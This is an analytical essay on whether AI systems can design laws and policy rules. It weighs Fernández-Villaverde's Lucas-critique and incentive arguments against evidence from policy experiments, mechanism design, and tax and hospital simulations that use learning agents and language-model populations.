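Random enforcement is also easier to defend than random eligibility. A cheater who is caught while another escapes still knew what the law required, but a household that loses a benefit lottery to an equally poor one has done nothing wrong. Geary and Gouk acknowledge this objection but reply that a single rule strict enough to deter gaming also turns away qualified people, often those least able to game. They add that people will believe in a lottery only if the rule-maker really draws as announced, which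 may require audits or publicly verifiable random numbers. An official who can alter answers on a form, as some did in Colombia, could also alter a secret draw.

Many tax offices use a formula fitted to past cases to choose whom to audit. They can keep the formula secret without hiding anyone's legal duties, but advisers with many clients can still work out what triggers an audit. If the office also picks some returns at random, every return has some chance of being audited. Random audits also provide the new data the office needs to retrain the formula.

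## The argument against automated lawmaking, premise by premise

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who uses machine learning in his own research, has argued in detail against letting machines choose the rules people live by. He wrote *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020) mainly to answer writers who hoped that AI would make a planned economy work. He thinks societies should keep relying on simple rules such as first possession (whoever first takes an unowned thing owns it), voluntary exchange and the duty to keep agreements. In his follow-up, *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?* (2021), he applies the same reasoning directly to legal rules.

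He doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learned rule summarises how people behaved under past policy.
2. A new law changes how people behave.
3. Without a structural model, data cannot show what the change will be.
4. For most laws, experiments cannot supply the missing evidence.
5. People lack an incentive to reveal what a planner needs to know.

He concludes that machines will not replace the simple rules that legal systems developed over centuries. The first four premises apply the Lucas critique to machine learning, and if they hold, a machine can't forecast what a new law will do. The incentive problem would remain even if a machine could forecast perfectly, and he considers it the hardest to overcome.

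### Records that include changes of policy

Fernández-Villaverde writes that any variation in policy makes earlier observations useless unless the researcher has a structural model. "Useless" is too strong, because in the Kenyan experiment disclosing a formula made it only moderately less accurate, and Indonesian households kept buying televisions. People do respond to new rules, but a forecast from old data may be slightly or badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the premise alone.

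Old records may also cover more than one policy. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, accept Lucas's point but argue that AI can overcome it when the training data include the right policy experiments, because a model can then learn how people reacted to each change. Suppose regions have paid different monthly benefits to households under an income limit. Where the benefit was 50 dollars, 2 percent of households moved their reported income to just below the limit, and where it was 100 dollars, 4 percent did. A model that treats the size of the benefit as one more feature would predict about 6 percent at 150 dollars, even though no region has paid that amount and the model contains no theory of what households want.

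This is only safe for policies close to ones that have been tried. At 1,000 dollars a month, hiring a consultant might become worthwhile, and nobody could tell that from the records. The records are even less help with a new kind of rule, such as one that counts wealth instead of income. Danielsson and Uthemann accept this limit, which they take from the economist Christopher Sims. The regions' reasons for choosing different benefits also matter. If they raised benefits when factories closed, the model may attribute the effects of the closures to the benefits.

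Even within financial regulation, Danielsson and Uthemann find that some tasks suit AI far better than others. AI is well suited to checking whether banks comply with the rules, since data are plentiful, the rules seldom change between decisions, and most mistakes do little harm. Preventing a systemic banking crisis is much harder. A typical rich country suffers such a crisis in one year out of 43, each crisis differs in its details, and authorities usually find out afterwards which data they should have watched.

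Fernández-Villaverde has a similar worry about monetary policy. His rule of thumb is that a complex neural network needs about 10 million labelled examples, or perhaps 100,000 if its designers are careful. The United States had 292 reliable quarterly observations of output by the end of 2019, and the early ones become less informative as the economy changes. Developers can now reduce the number of examples a task requires by first training a system on a large body of general material. This helps the system make better use of the 292 observations but doesn't add new ones.

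### The airline upgrade

Fernández-Villaverde uses his own flights from Philadelphia to Boston to show why data need a model. If a business-class ticket was cheap enough, he bought it. Otherwise he bought economy and hoped that his frequent-flier status would get him a free upgrade. The airline could learn from its sales records how travellers like him responded to prices. Then it changed its upgrade rules to favour people who bought expensive tickets, as he did when he flew to Europe. His chance of an upgrade improved, so he became less willing to pay for business class. He argues that the airline could not have predicted how much less willing from any amount of machine learning on the old sales.

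Suppose a business seat is worth 300 dollars more to a traveler than an economy seat, and an economy ticket gives him a 20 percent chance of an upgrade. That chance is worth 60 dollars to him on average, so he will pay up to 240 dollars extra to be sure of the better seat. If the new rules raise his chance to 50 percent, he will pay only 150 dollars extra. A formula fitted to the old sales would wrongly predict that he still buys the business ticket at 200 dollars extra.

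An economist who understands his decision can do better with the same records. They show that he stopped buying at 240 dollars when the chance of an upgrade was 20 percent. Since 240 is 80 percent of 300, the seat must be worth 300 dollars to him, so at a 50 percent chance he would stop buying at 150. If he dislikes risk, he will pay more than this, and the economist would also have to estimate his risk aversion. The chance of an upgrade also falls if more travellers wait for one.

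So the airline needs a model of how travellers decide, but nothing in the example prevents a machine from building one. Fernández-Villaverde concedes that machine learning can help to estimate structural models, but says this is far from what the advocates of "digital socialism" have in mind. It is close to what a careful legislature would want, however, and the strategy-robust formula in Kenya came from a model of this kind. The remaining risk is the ordinary one that the model is wrong. Hurtado found that the supposedly fixed parameters of a structural model drifted, which should caution both human and machine modellers.

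A few measured responses to a policy can sometimes replace a full model. *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* (Chetty, 2008) brings together formulas that use such responses to calculate a policy's effect on welfare, without estimating the preferences behind them. For example, suppose a town raises its tax on a drink from 1 dollar a bottle to 1.10 dollars, and sales fall from 1,000 bottles to 980. Revenue rises by 78 dollars, from 1,000 to 1,078. Buyers lose about 99 dollars, made up of 10 cents on each of the 980 bottles they still buy and about 5 cents on each of the 20 they give up. The increase therefore costs buyers about 21 dollars more than it raises. The town can calculate this without knowing why sales fell.

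Such formulas work best for small changes to existing policies. A tax of 5 dollars might send people to shops in the next town, and their reaction to a tax of 10 cents wouldn't show this. The fall in sales is a reduced-form fact about behaviour under the current policy, so Lucas's objection applies again as the reform gets larger.

### What trials can measure

If a policy isn't in the records, a government can try it out. Fernández-Villaverde accepts that companies experiment all the time, but he sees two barriers for governments. Experiments raise ethical problems, especially in health and education, and a small trial can't show what happens when a policy applies to everyone. A café owner who moves the soda stand closer to the till can measure the effect on sales, because one café has almost no influence on national prices or diets. If a government orders every shop in the country to do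 the same, national prices and diets will change.

His main example is charter schools, which are publicly funded but run themselves. Research in Boston found clear benefits for children whose motivated parents had applied. It couldn't show how the schools would work for families who never applied, or what would happen to the market for teachers if all schools became charter schools. Suppose ten trial schools raise test scores by 6 points, but 4 of those points come from hiring good teachers away from 500 other schools. Extending the scheme to every school would then raise scores by only about 2 points, since there would be no other schools to hire from.

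A larger trial can detect this. The government could randomly assign some cities to convert a tenth of their schools and others to convert all of them. If the gain is 6 points in the first group and 2 in the second, officials will know that the effect shrinks with scale. Fernández-Villaverde acknowledges in a footnote that researchers have used a large-scale experiment to estimate such effects. In another footnote, he accepts that an economist can fit a model of the whole economy to reproduce the result of a small trial, then use the model to study a national reform. He counts this as support for his view because the method still requires a structural model.

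Governments can also learn from staged roll-outs. If a lottery picks twenty of forty districts to receive a new benefit this year, and the rest receive it in two years, officials can compare the two groups in the meantime. Every district gets the benefit in the end, which answers part of the ethical objection. Many laws already take effect in stages, so the main novelty would be the lottery. In a *natural experiment*, circumstances create the comparison groups, for instance when a change in a school boundary puts similar families under different rules. Fernández-Villaverde grants that machine learning is useful for evaluating policy with such data, but he thinks the data can answer only a limited range of questions.

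Both methods have weaknesses. Households that know a benefit is coming in two years may change their behaviour before it arrives. *CompLex*, a review of complexity science in law, cautions that establishing cause and effect in past data isn't enough for robust forecasts when conditions keep changing.

The premise that experiments are out of reach for "most" laws is too pessimistic for the rules whose numbers officials are most likely to let a machine set. These include benefit levels, inspection schedules, licence conditions and fines, which a country can vary by district. A country can't try two exchange rates or two constitutions at once, so whether the premise holds for most laws depends on which laws one counts.

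### Machines that design experiments

In 2020 Fernández-Villaverde described machine learning as massive data fitting that offers very little insight into structural models. That is no longer a good description of what AI systems do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well such systems choose experiments in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research problems about AI development, such as selecting the data for training a language model. Each system proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the system interpreted the results. The coding agent was the same in every run. The 24 recruited experts worked with the same agent and computing budget, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

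The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Where the expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach a given score, Claude needed about 10. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A system that can do this is choosing which facts to find, so the objection that it only summarises past data doesn't apply.

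But policy research is slower and messier. In these tests, scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes, and the score contained little noise. Each run lasted at most 120 hours, so a machine could complete 146 of them in the two years that a modest policy trial might take. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the problems, which is closer to the position of a legislature that isn't sure how to measure success. The efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, then fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to use the scoring method.

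A weakness in statistical judgement could matter more. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. This would be a serious fault in policy. Suppose employment rises by 1 percentage point more in twenty trial towns than in twenty others, and towns typically differ by 2 points for unrelated reasons. Chance alone would make the gap between the two groups vary by about 0.63 points, so a gap of 1 point is weak evidence that the policy worked.

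Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented method among the 540 AI submissions they classified, or among the experts' submissions. The models also improved at predicting an experiment's score before anyone ran it, which is closer to what a legislature needs. They closed about half of the gap between naively guessing that the next score would equal the last one and making the best prediction that noise allows. But the models had the scores of earlier experiments when they made these predictions, and a legislature considering a new kind of law has no such scores.

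Some of the skill may carry over, because choosing trials well is worth more when each one takes two years, and the habit of asking which result would settle a question isn't specific to computing. But an employer in a trial district, unlike a neural network, knows it is part of an experiment and may hire a few extra people to influence the final law. This difference is hard to overcome. Success on these problems is good evidence against the view that AI can only fit patterns, but much weaker evidence that it could run a programme of policy trials.

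### What people will not tell a planner

The premise about incentives goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts on which an economy depends are never all in one place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house has just come free. Statistics lump such cases together and lose the details that matter, so a central planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the world from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

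Fernández-Villaverde uses his department's teaching schedule to illustrate the problem. Each year about 32 economists submit their preferred courses and times, and finding the best allocation takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But the requests aren't honest, and more computing power wouldn't change that. A professor who wouldn't much mind teaching a large course on a new topic has no reason to admit it, because he would get no extra pay for the extra work, so he asks for a small class on an old topic instead.

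The department could ask everyone to name a price for each course, but then people would bid strategically. Suppose teaching a course takes 1,000 dollars' worth of effort for Ana and 3,000 for Ben. Ana thinks Ben dislikes the course and will ask for 5,000, so she asks for 4,000. Ben asks for 3,500 and gets the job, although it is three times as hard for him.

*Mechanism design*, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by being honest, has a well-known remedy. The department gives the course to the lower bidder but pays the price the other person bid. If both are honest, Ana teaches and receives 3,000 dollars. Bidding lower wouldn't change her pay, and bidding above 3,000 would lose her a job worth 2,000 to her after subtracting the cost of her effort. Ben could win only by bidding less than 1,000, and he would then receive 1,000 for work that costs him 3,000.

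Fernández-Villaverde concedes that a mechanism like this might exist for his department, but he expects that it would be enormously complicated once it allowed for colleagues who deal with each other year after year, and that it wouldn't scale to larger problems. Complexity is a weaker objection if machines can help design the mechanism, but people must still understand it well enough to see that honesty is in their interest. The auction also pays out 3,000 dollars of the department's money to get 1,000 dollars' worth of effort. Ana and Ben could agree in advance that he will ask for 6,000, and the auction doesn't make Ana prepare her lectures.

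Hayek's own claim, that local knowledge can't travel to the centre, looks more vulnerable to AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can turn much of what local managers know into data, and can process far more of it at headquarters. In their model a firm has $N$ local managers, and headquarters can take in information from $K$ of them. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve without headquarters. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is better whenever

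$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With ten cafés and $\alpha$ at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only two of them needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by more than 6.2 to guarantee that central ownership does better. If it can follow all ten, a factor of 1.24 is enough.

In his published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move from the centre to local businesses. For example, AI might give an independent café owner the marketing and supply skills of a chain's headquarters. He also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty as central planning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026)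 on a blog about Hayek's ideas.

The model by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leaves out people who falsify the data headquarters collects. They mention Walmart, whose tills give its head office detailed knowledge of local demand. Those data are reliable because customers have no reason to fake a purchase. If a government used the same data to decide who was poor, some customers would pay in cash or shop elsewhere. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists gamed metrics and the difficulty of getting truthful answers among the problems AI planning would still face. The economist Daron Acemoglu adds, in Khaleej Times' *Would AI enabled communism work*, that Hayek was concerned with how people create information as well as how they use it. For example, nobody can collect data on demand for a product that no one has thought of selling.

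The claim about incentives is therefore stronger than the claim that knowledge can't be passed on. But it applies mainly to planners who assign jobs or goods, and many laws do neither. A speed limit doesn't require anyone to find out how much each driver's time is worth. A tax on pollution lets each firm decide how far to cut its emissions, based on what it knows about its costs. A machine that set the rate of such a tax would leave decisions about emissions to "the man on the spot", as Hayek recommended.

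### Human legislators have the same problems

A parliament that creates a new benefit works from the same records as a machine would, and people will adapt to its law just as much, so it also needs a structural model or a trial. Danielsson and Uthemann note that many of the problems facing AI in financial regulation also affect human decision-makers. If the first four premises show that machines shouldn't make new laws, they seem to show the same about parliaments.

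Fernández-Villaverde would probably accept much of this. He has little faith in enlightened legislators or expert committees, and thinks good rules emerged as thousands of judges, lawyers and merchants kept what worked and dropped what didn't. He compares this process to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. This makes his argument consistent, but it is an argument against ambitious legislation in general, and applies almost equally whether a machine or a committee writes the laws.

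It also leaves much of modern law without an alternative. *Simple monetary rules* (Taylor, 2021) lists the legal scholar Richard Epstein's six simple rules, which Fernández-Villaverde's title echoes. They cover individual rights, first possession, contracts, compensation for harm, the state's power to take property, and taxation to pay for public goods. None of them determines which households should get help with food or how much Medicare should pay for a patient with heart failure. As long as a state provides these benefits, somebody has to set the eligibility thresholds and payment rates, and the useful question is whether machines set them better than officials do.

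Evolved rules come from past behaviour too, but generations of people have already tried to exploit them, so the experience behind them includes a good deal of adaptation. This gives them an advantage over a newly fitted formula. But a rule can survive without being good. Fernández-Villaverde believes that the rules that survived made some people better off and nobody worse off, yet for centuries English common law gave a wife's movable property to her husband when they married. It took acts of Parliament in 1870 and 1882 to get rid of this simple, evolved rule.

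Machines and parliaments may differ most in speed. Changing rules often makes people's responses harder to predict, and parliaments mostly avoid this because they are slow. A legislature that used a machine could limit how often the rules change.

### Whether simple rules are harder to game

A simple rule gives people fewer features to manipulate and is easier to check. It also reduces the advantage of those who can pay experts to study it. Banking offers some support for simple rules. Before 2008, regulators let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they needed. Danielsson and Uthemann note that banks that later failed had reported capital levels that showed no sign of trouble, and that authorities have since moved away from banks' internal models towards simple buffers.

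But simple rules also create opportunities for gaming. Suppose a bank has $5 million of capital and earns $1 on every $100 it lends to safe borrowers and $3 on every $100 it lends to risky ones. The table shows its profit, in millions of dollars, if it makes only one kind of loan.

| Capital required per 100 dollars lent | Profit from safe loans | Profit from risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for every loan | 1.0 | 3.0 |
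| 2 for safe loans, 8 for risky ones | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 for safe loans, 3 for risky ones, because the bank's model understates the risk | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The detailed rule steers an honest bank towards safe loans, but a bank that manipulates its model can make twice as much from risky ones. The simple rule removes the reason to manipulate the model, but it makes risky lending three times as profitable as safe lending, so even an honest bank will make risky loans.

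How well a rule resists gaming depends more on how hard or expensive its features are to change, and how much people gain by changing them, than on how many features it has. In earlier examples, people gamed very simple rules, such as England's window tax and the welfare office's income limit, and using two measures of need instead of one made gaming less profitable. First possession is about as simple as a rule can be, but when internet addresses went to whoever registered them first, speculators registered the names of well-known companies and offered to sell them to those companies.

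## Testing laws on simulated populations

Fernández-Villaverde argued that records of past behaviour can't show how people will respond to a new law. One reply is to simulate an economy, try many possible rules in it, and keep the one that works best once its inhabitants have adapted. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) did this for income tax, and most later attempts follow its design.

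### How rules and behaviour adapt together

The search has two levels. At the inner level, simulated people try different behaviour under the current rule and learn what leaves them best off. At the outer level, a program called the planner changes the rule, measures how well it works once the simulated people have adjusted, and keeps the changes that help.

For example, the welfare office could simulate the households in the earlier example, half of which can inflate their bills. The search would then run as follows:

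1. The planner pays households their reported bills times a weight of 1.
2. Households that can game try reporting different amounts, and find that inflating their bills by 200 dollars pays best.
3. The planner corrects the average payment and measures the error, which is 1.
4. It tries a weight of 0.5. Households now do best by inflating their bills by only 100 dollars, and the error falls to 0.31.
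5. After trying more weights, it settles near 0.59, where the error is 0.29.

This is the strategy-robust weight, and the planner has found it without a formula for how households respond. But it has to give households time to adjust. If it evaluated each new weight while they were still inflating their bills by 200 dollars, it would choose 0.50, the same weight the first retraining produced.

The planner and the workers usually learn at the same time, which makes learning unstable. If the planner sets high taxes at random early in training, workers can learn that work never pays. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained their workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 percent. They also made the planner keep varying its rates so that workers learned to respond to many different taxes.

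### The AI Economist's taxes

The simulated workers move around a small map, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Skilled builders earn more per house. In each of ten tax periods, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's main goal is to maximise equality times productivity, where productivity is total income and equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount.

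The planner scored 16 percent higher on this measure than the best alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47 percent and reduced productivity by 11 percent. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) reported a smaller advantage over Saez's formula in the journal version of *The AI Economist*, 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten. In a simpler economy where the formula is known to be optimal, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as the formula.

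Saez's formula for the tax rate on an extra coin of income is

$$\tau = \frac{1-G}{1-G+\alpha e}$$

Here $G$ is the weight the government's goal gives to people above that income, compared with an average of 1, and $\alpha$ describes how incomes are distributed. The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1 percent. A standard regression on the simulated tax records estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If $G$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 cuts the tax rate from 26 to 9 percent.

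The regression did not account for how workers affect each other. When the tax rate in a high bracket rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the workers who gathered them earned less, even though their own incomes never reached that bracket. Simulation is good at finding such indirect effects.

The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 40 percent on the first 100 coins in a period and 10 percent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays 50. If the two rates were swapped, the steady worker would pay 20 and the other would still pay 50. Accordingly, the workers alternated when top rates were relatively low but not under a version of the US tax schedule, whose rates rise with income. The AI planner lost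 some revenue to this but still did better than the alternatives.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a fixed tax schedule from the AI planner on groups of four people, who played a similar game for money. The schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and significantly better on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. This is encouraging, but the researchers had removed trading from the game because they could not make it easy enough to use. They had divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people produced less than the simulated workers.

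### Later simulations

Newer systems often use language models as the taxpayers. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 imaginary Americans with copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, giving each one skills and a life story based on census data. Each chose how many hours to work, and another copy, the planner, set the taxes. When the planner could change taxes every 8 steps, it reached 62 percent of the best achievable welfare. With 128 steps between changes, which gave workers time to adjust, it reached 90 percent.

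Its final schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over the US one. The researchers then tested variations on it, one of which raised welfare by 114 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because welfare depends partly on whether workers say they are satisfied with their taxes. The penalty for dissatisfaction is so large that getting one tax bracket wrong halves a worker's well-being. The distribution of pre-tax incomes barely changed, so much of the gain may have come from redistribution and from setting rates that the simulated workers liked.

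*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. Each household's language model decided how much to work and spend, and reviewed its past decisions every quarter. After about 40 months, the AI planner began to outperform both Saez's formula and the US tax schedule, as measured by equality times productivity.

In TaxAgent, the economy without taxes had the lowest productivity and unemployment above 10 percent. In the AI Economist, the untaxed economy was always the most productive. One possible reason is that wages and prices in TaxAgent fall when households spend too little, whereas the AI Economist has no comparable effect. A finance ministry would want to know whether redistribution raises or lowers output, but the two simulations produced opposite results.

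Wang and colleagues use a hospital simulation to search for rules written as short programs that an inspector can read line by line. A language model edits the programs, which set variables such as bonuses and hospital capacity. Simulated medical teams can respond by recording false diagnoses, choosing easy patients, delaying treatment, or changing how hard they work or who gets scarce resources. Under a balanced mix of financial and quality incentives, larger bonuses made measured performance a worse guide to health. The correlation between the two fell from −0.45 without a bonus fund to −0.84 with the largest one.

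A search that optimized only for profit raised the rate of false coding from 0.758 to 0.807. The table shows the results for a mixed goal that included penalties for false coding and other harms.

| Rules | False coding | Patients rejected | Hospital funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking baseline | 0.758 | 0.068 | 7,288 |
| Best rules the search started from | 0 | 0.058 | 5,446 |
| Rules the search found | 0 | 0.033 | 5,481 |

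The starting rules had already eliminated false coding, so the search mainly improved on them by finding rules that rejected fewer patients. When it started only from neutral rules, it did not find comparable ones. The search could also adjust some of the parameters that determine how the simulated medical teams respond, including how they weigh the gains from false coding against the risk of an audit. A government can't directly set how real doctors weigh these things, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the rules themselves.

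### Does this answer the Lucas critique?

Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its simulated workers adapt along with the policy. This is partly right, since the models Lucas criticised kept people's habits fixed when policy changed. But such a simulation is a structural model, so its forecasts depend on what its designers assume about people's aims, options and knowledge.

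If real households find gaming easier than the simulated ones do, the planner will choose too large a weight, just as an office that underestimates gaming would. Running the simulation for longer can't reveal the mistake, because every run makes the same assumption about how hard gaming is.

The actions available to simulated people matter just as much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on people responding only in the ways it models. Its workers can't hide income, and those in the LLM Economist can only change their hours. A consultant who earns 100,000 dollars and faces a 50 percent tax might earn 90,000 and pay 45,000 if all she can do is work less. If she can instead keep earning 100,000 and move 60,000 of it into a company taxed at 20 percent, the state collects only 32,000, and a planner whose model omits this option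 will set the rate too high.

Lucas's objection may also apply to populations simulated with language models, even though nobody has to write down what each simulated person wants. The models learned about behaviour from text by people who lived under past rules, and that text may contain little about how people would respond to an unfamiliar rule. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which uses language models to simulate bank customers, recommends treating the simulated behaviour as a cautious starting assumption rather than a settled structural model.

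### How well simulated people respond to incentives

The most direct recent evidence comes from two field trials that tried to increase COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in Ghana. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, 2026) simulated the participants with four open language models and GPT-4o. They trained the open models on related studies, a pilot sample of a fifth of the trial, or both, and tested the predictions on held-back participants. The table shows the predicted effect of paying Swedes 200 kronor to get vaccinated.

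| Source of the forecast | Effect on vaccination (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Four models trained on related studies | 45, 20, 8 and −5 |
| The same models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| The pilot itself, without a model | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 4.2 |
| Actual effect in the held-back sample | 4.7 |

The models trained on related studies gave conflicting predictions about whether the payment would help. Those trained on the pilot mostly repeated its result, including the sampling error. GPT-4o came close, but its answer matched the figure published before it was trained, so it may have reproduced the result from its training data.

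After training on the Swedish pilot, all four open models got better at predicting which individuals would get vaccinated, with squared error 15 to 17 percent lower than guessing the average rate would give. A simple regression on four attitude questions predicted individuals about as well. The models still underestimated the effect of the payment. A model can learn that people who trust vaccines tend to get vaccinated without learning how many others would get vaccinated for 200 kronor.

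Across all five Swedish interventions, predicting no effect was as accurate as the best model trained on the pilot. However, the trials were too small to rule out that some of the models had learned something about the effects.

These are older models, and newer ones may do better. But *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) found substantial bias with GPT-5.4, even when the model had about 127,000 characters of information on each participant. That test was about whether people had to opt in or out of organ donation and green energy, so it didn't involve payments.

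*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that language models are more reliable when they respond directly to information about payoffs than when they have to interpret what others are doing. Simulations of a simple tax change may therefore be more reliable than simulations of gaming, where an applicant might have to guess what an inspector will look for. The paper also warns that a model can match a human result for the wrong reason.

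Language models also tend to be less averse to losses than people, and to discount the future more, according to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025). Suppose hiding income brings in $150, with a 10 percent chance of losing that money and paying a $1,000 fine. The expected gain is $135 minus $100, or $35, so someone who weighs gains and losses equally will cheat. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily will count the expected fine as $200 and stay honest. A simulation based on language models could therefore exaggerate cheating and lead officials to make the rule stricter than necessary.

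Accurate totals don't rule out such mistakes. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that simulated groups cooperated much as human groups did, although the individual agents behaved differently from individual people. That may be enough to estimate a national total, but the cost of an eligibility cut-off depends heavily on what people just above it do. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers that researchers checked against census and labour statistics. It still presents simulation with language models as a complement to existing methods, useful for suggesting hypotheses and stress-testing them.

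### Do simulated actors find real loopholes?

In the AI Economist's game, some human players blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The simulated workers had not learned to do this. Unlike the human players, they could trade, which gave them less reason to shut out possible trading partners, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, it suggests that people may find strategies that extensive training misses.

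In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) used a simulation of companies to find a real tax scheme. They translated a small set of corporate and tax laws into code. A simulated US technology company could open subsidiaries in several countries and license or transfer its patent to them. The program generated many such plans and compared those in which the company did business in every main market. The company earned the same revenue before tax under each of these plans, so large differences in profit after tax pointed to possible loopholes.

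The most profitable plans relied on two provisions of Dutch law. Together, the provisions formed the "Dutch sandwich", part of an arrangement that multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. But the researchers built the simulation around this known scheme, so they had already supplied the relevant laws and actions. Finding unknown schemes would require encoding far more law, which *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) describes as costly.

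A benchmark published in August 2026 appears to show much broader success. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (Shu and Wei, 2026) compared nine ways to predict how sellers, creators and others respond when an online platform changes its rules. Shu and Wei's simulator scored 0.836 on average over 72 cases, and the best conventional method, a list of risks, scored 0.670.

The cases draw on real events, but the scores measure agreement with the responses the researchers expected, not observed ones. The expected response is "strategic reoptimization" in 56 of the 72 cases, so always giving that answer would match 78 percent of them. The sequence of expected responses also repeats exactly every 18 cases, even though the platforms change. Shu and Wei say they don't claim to predict exact outcomes, and they call for independent experts to label the cases. As it stands, the benchmark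 is very weak evidence that anyone can predict adaptation.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a better design. For each of the 1,260 AI policies in the dataset, the researchers give a model only information from before the decision and check its predictions against evidence collected afterwards. Some of that evidence is expert assessment rather than measured behaviour, but they keep the two separate.

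### What would justify a law

Job-training research offers a useful standard. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026) tests a statistical method that estimates a programme's effect by comparing participants with similar people who did not take part. The method passed a check against 37 randomised trials because its estimates were about as accurate as the trials' own. The researchers could then give a margin of error of about 4,063 dollars either way for a new programme, assuming the method's errors for that programme will be like those in the 37 trials.

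A simulator of laws would need a similar record. Its operators could use it to forecast the effects of several dozen real reforms and publish the forecasts before the results came in, so that the results couldn't influence them. It would have to predict how much behaviour changed more accurately than a simple regression or a forecast of no change. Suppose its typical error over 40 benefit reforms is 3 percentage points, and it predicts that a new rule will raise employment by 4 points. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, so employment could fall. Even a good record with small changes to benefits would be little evidence that the simulator could predict the effects of an entirely new kind of law.

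A planner that compares many rules also tends to pick one whose simulated score is too high. Suppose 1,000 rules are equally good and the simulator's errors are independent, with a typical size of 3 points. The top-scoring rule will appear almost 10 points better than average. Officials would therefore need to test the winning rule separately, even if the simulator is accurate on average. They could start by running it in a simulator that another team built on different assumptions. If the rule does well in one and badly in the other, as the untaxed economy did in the AI Economist and TaxAgent, they should find out why before going further.

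Officials could test whether a simulator can find loopholes by giving it laws whose loopholes were discovered only after its models were trained. If it missed most of the loopholes that people used, its failure to find any in a new bill would be very weak evidence that the bill had none.

A simulation can justify rejecting a draft law much sooner than it can justify passing one. If simulated companies find a profitable way around the draft, a lawyer can check each step against the text and an accountant can check the savings. Neither has to trust the rest of the simulation. If the companies find nothing, the simulation's designers may have left out the action real companies would take. Officials would still need a real trial before adopting the law, but the simulation could help them choose which versions to try.

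## Exact rules, broad standards and AI-assisted avoidance

Lawmakers who expect people to adapt can write a law as a rule or a standard. A *rule* specifies in advance what the law requires, as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour does. A *standard* leaves a judge or official to decide what the law requires after somebody has acted. *To Thine Own Self Be True?* (Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, 2021) gives the example of Montana, where until 1998 drivers on some highways could go at any speed that was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions.

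Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by their costs. A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to work out its content first. A standard costs more to use, because people have to guess what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide. Suppose a rule costs 2 million dollars to write and 100 dollars per case to apply, while a standard costs 200,000 dollars to write and 2,000 dollars per case. The rule is cheaper if it covers more than about 950 cases.

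Kaplow also separated this choice from the choice between simple and complex law. A rule can be a single number or fill ten thousand pages. Either way, lawmakers settle its content in advance, so anyone planning a way around it can read it first.

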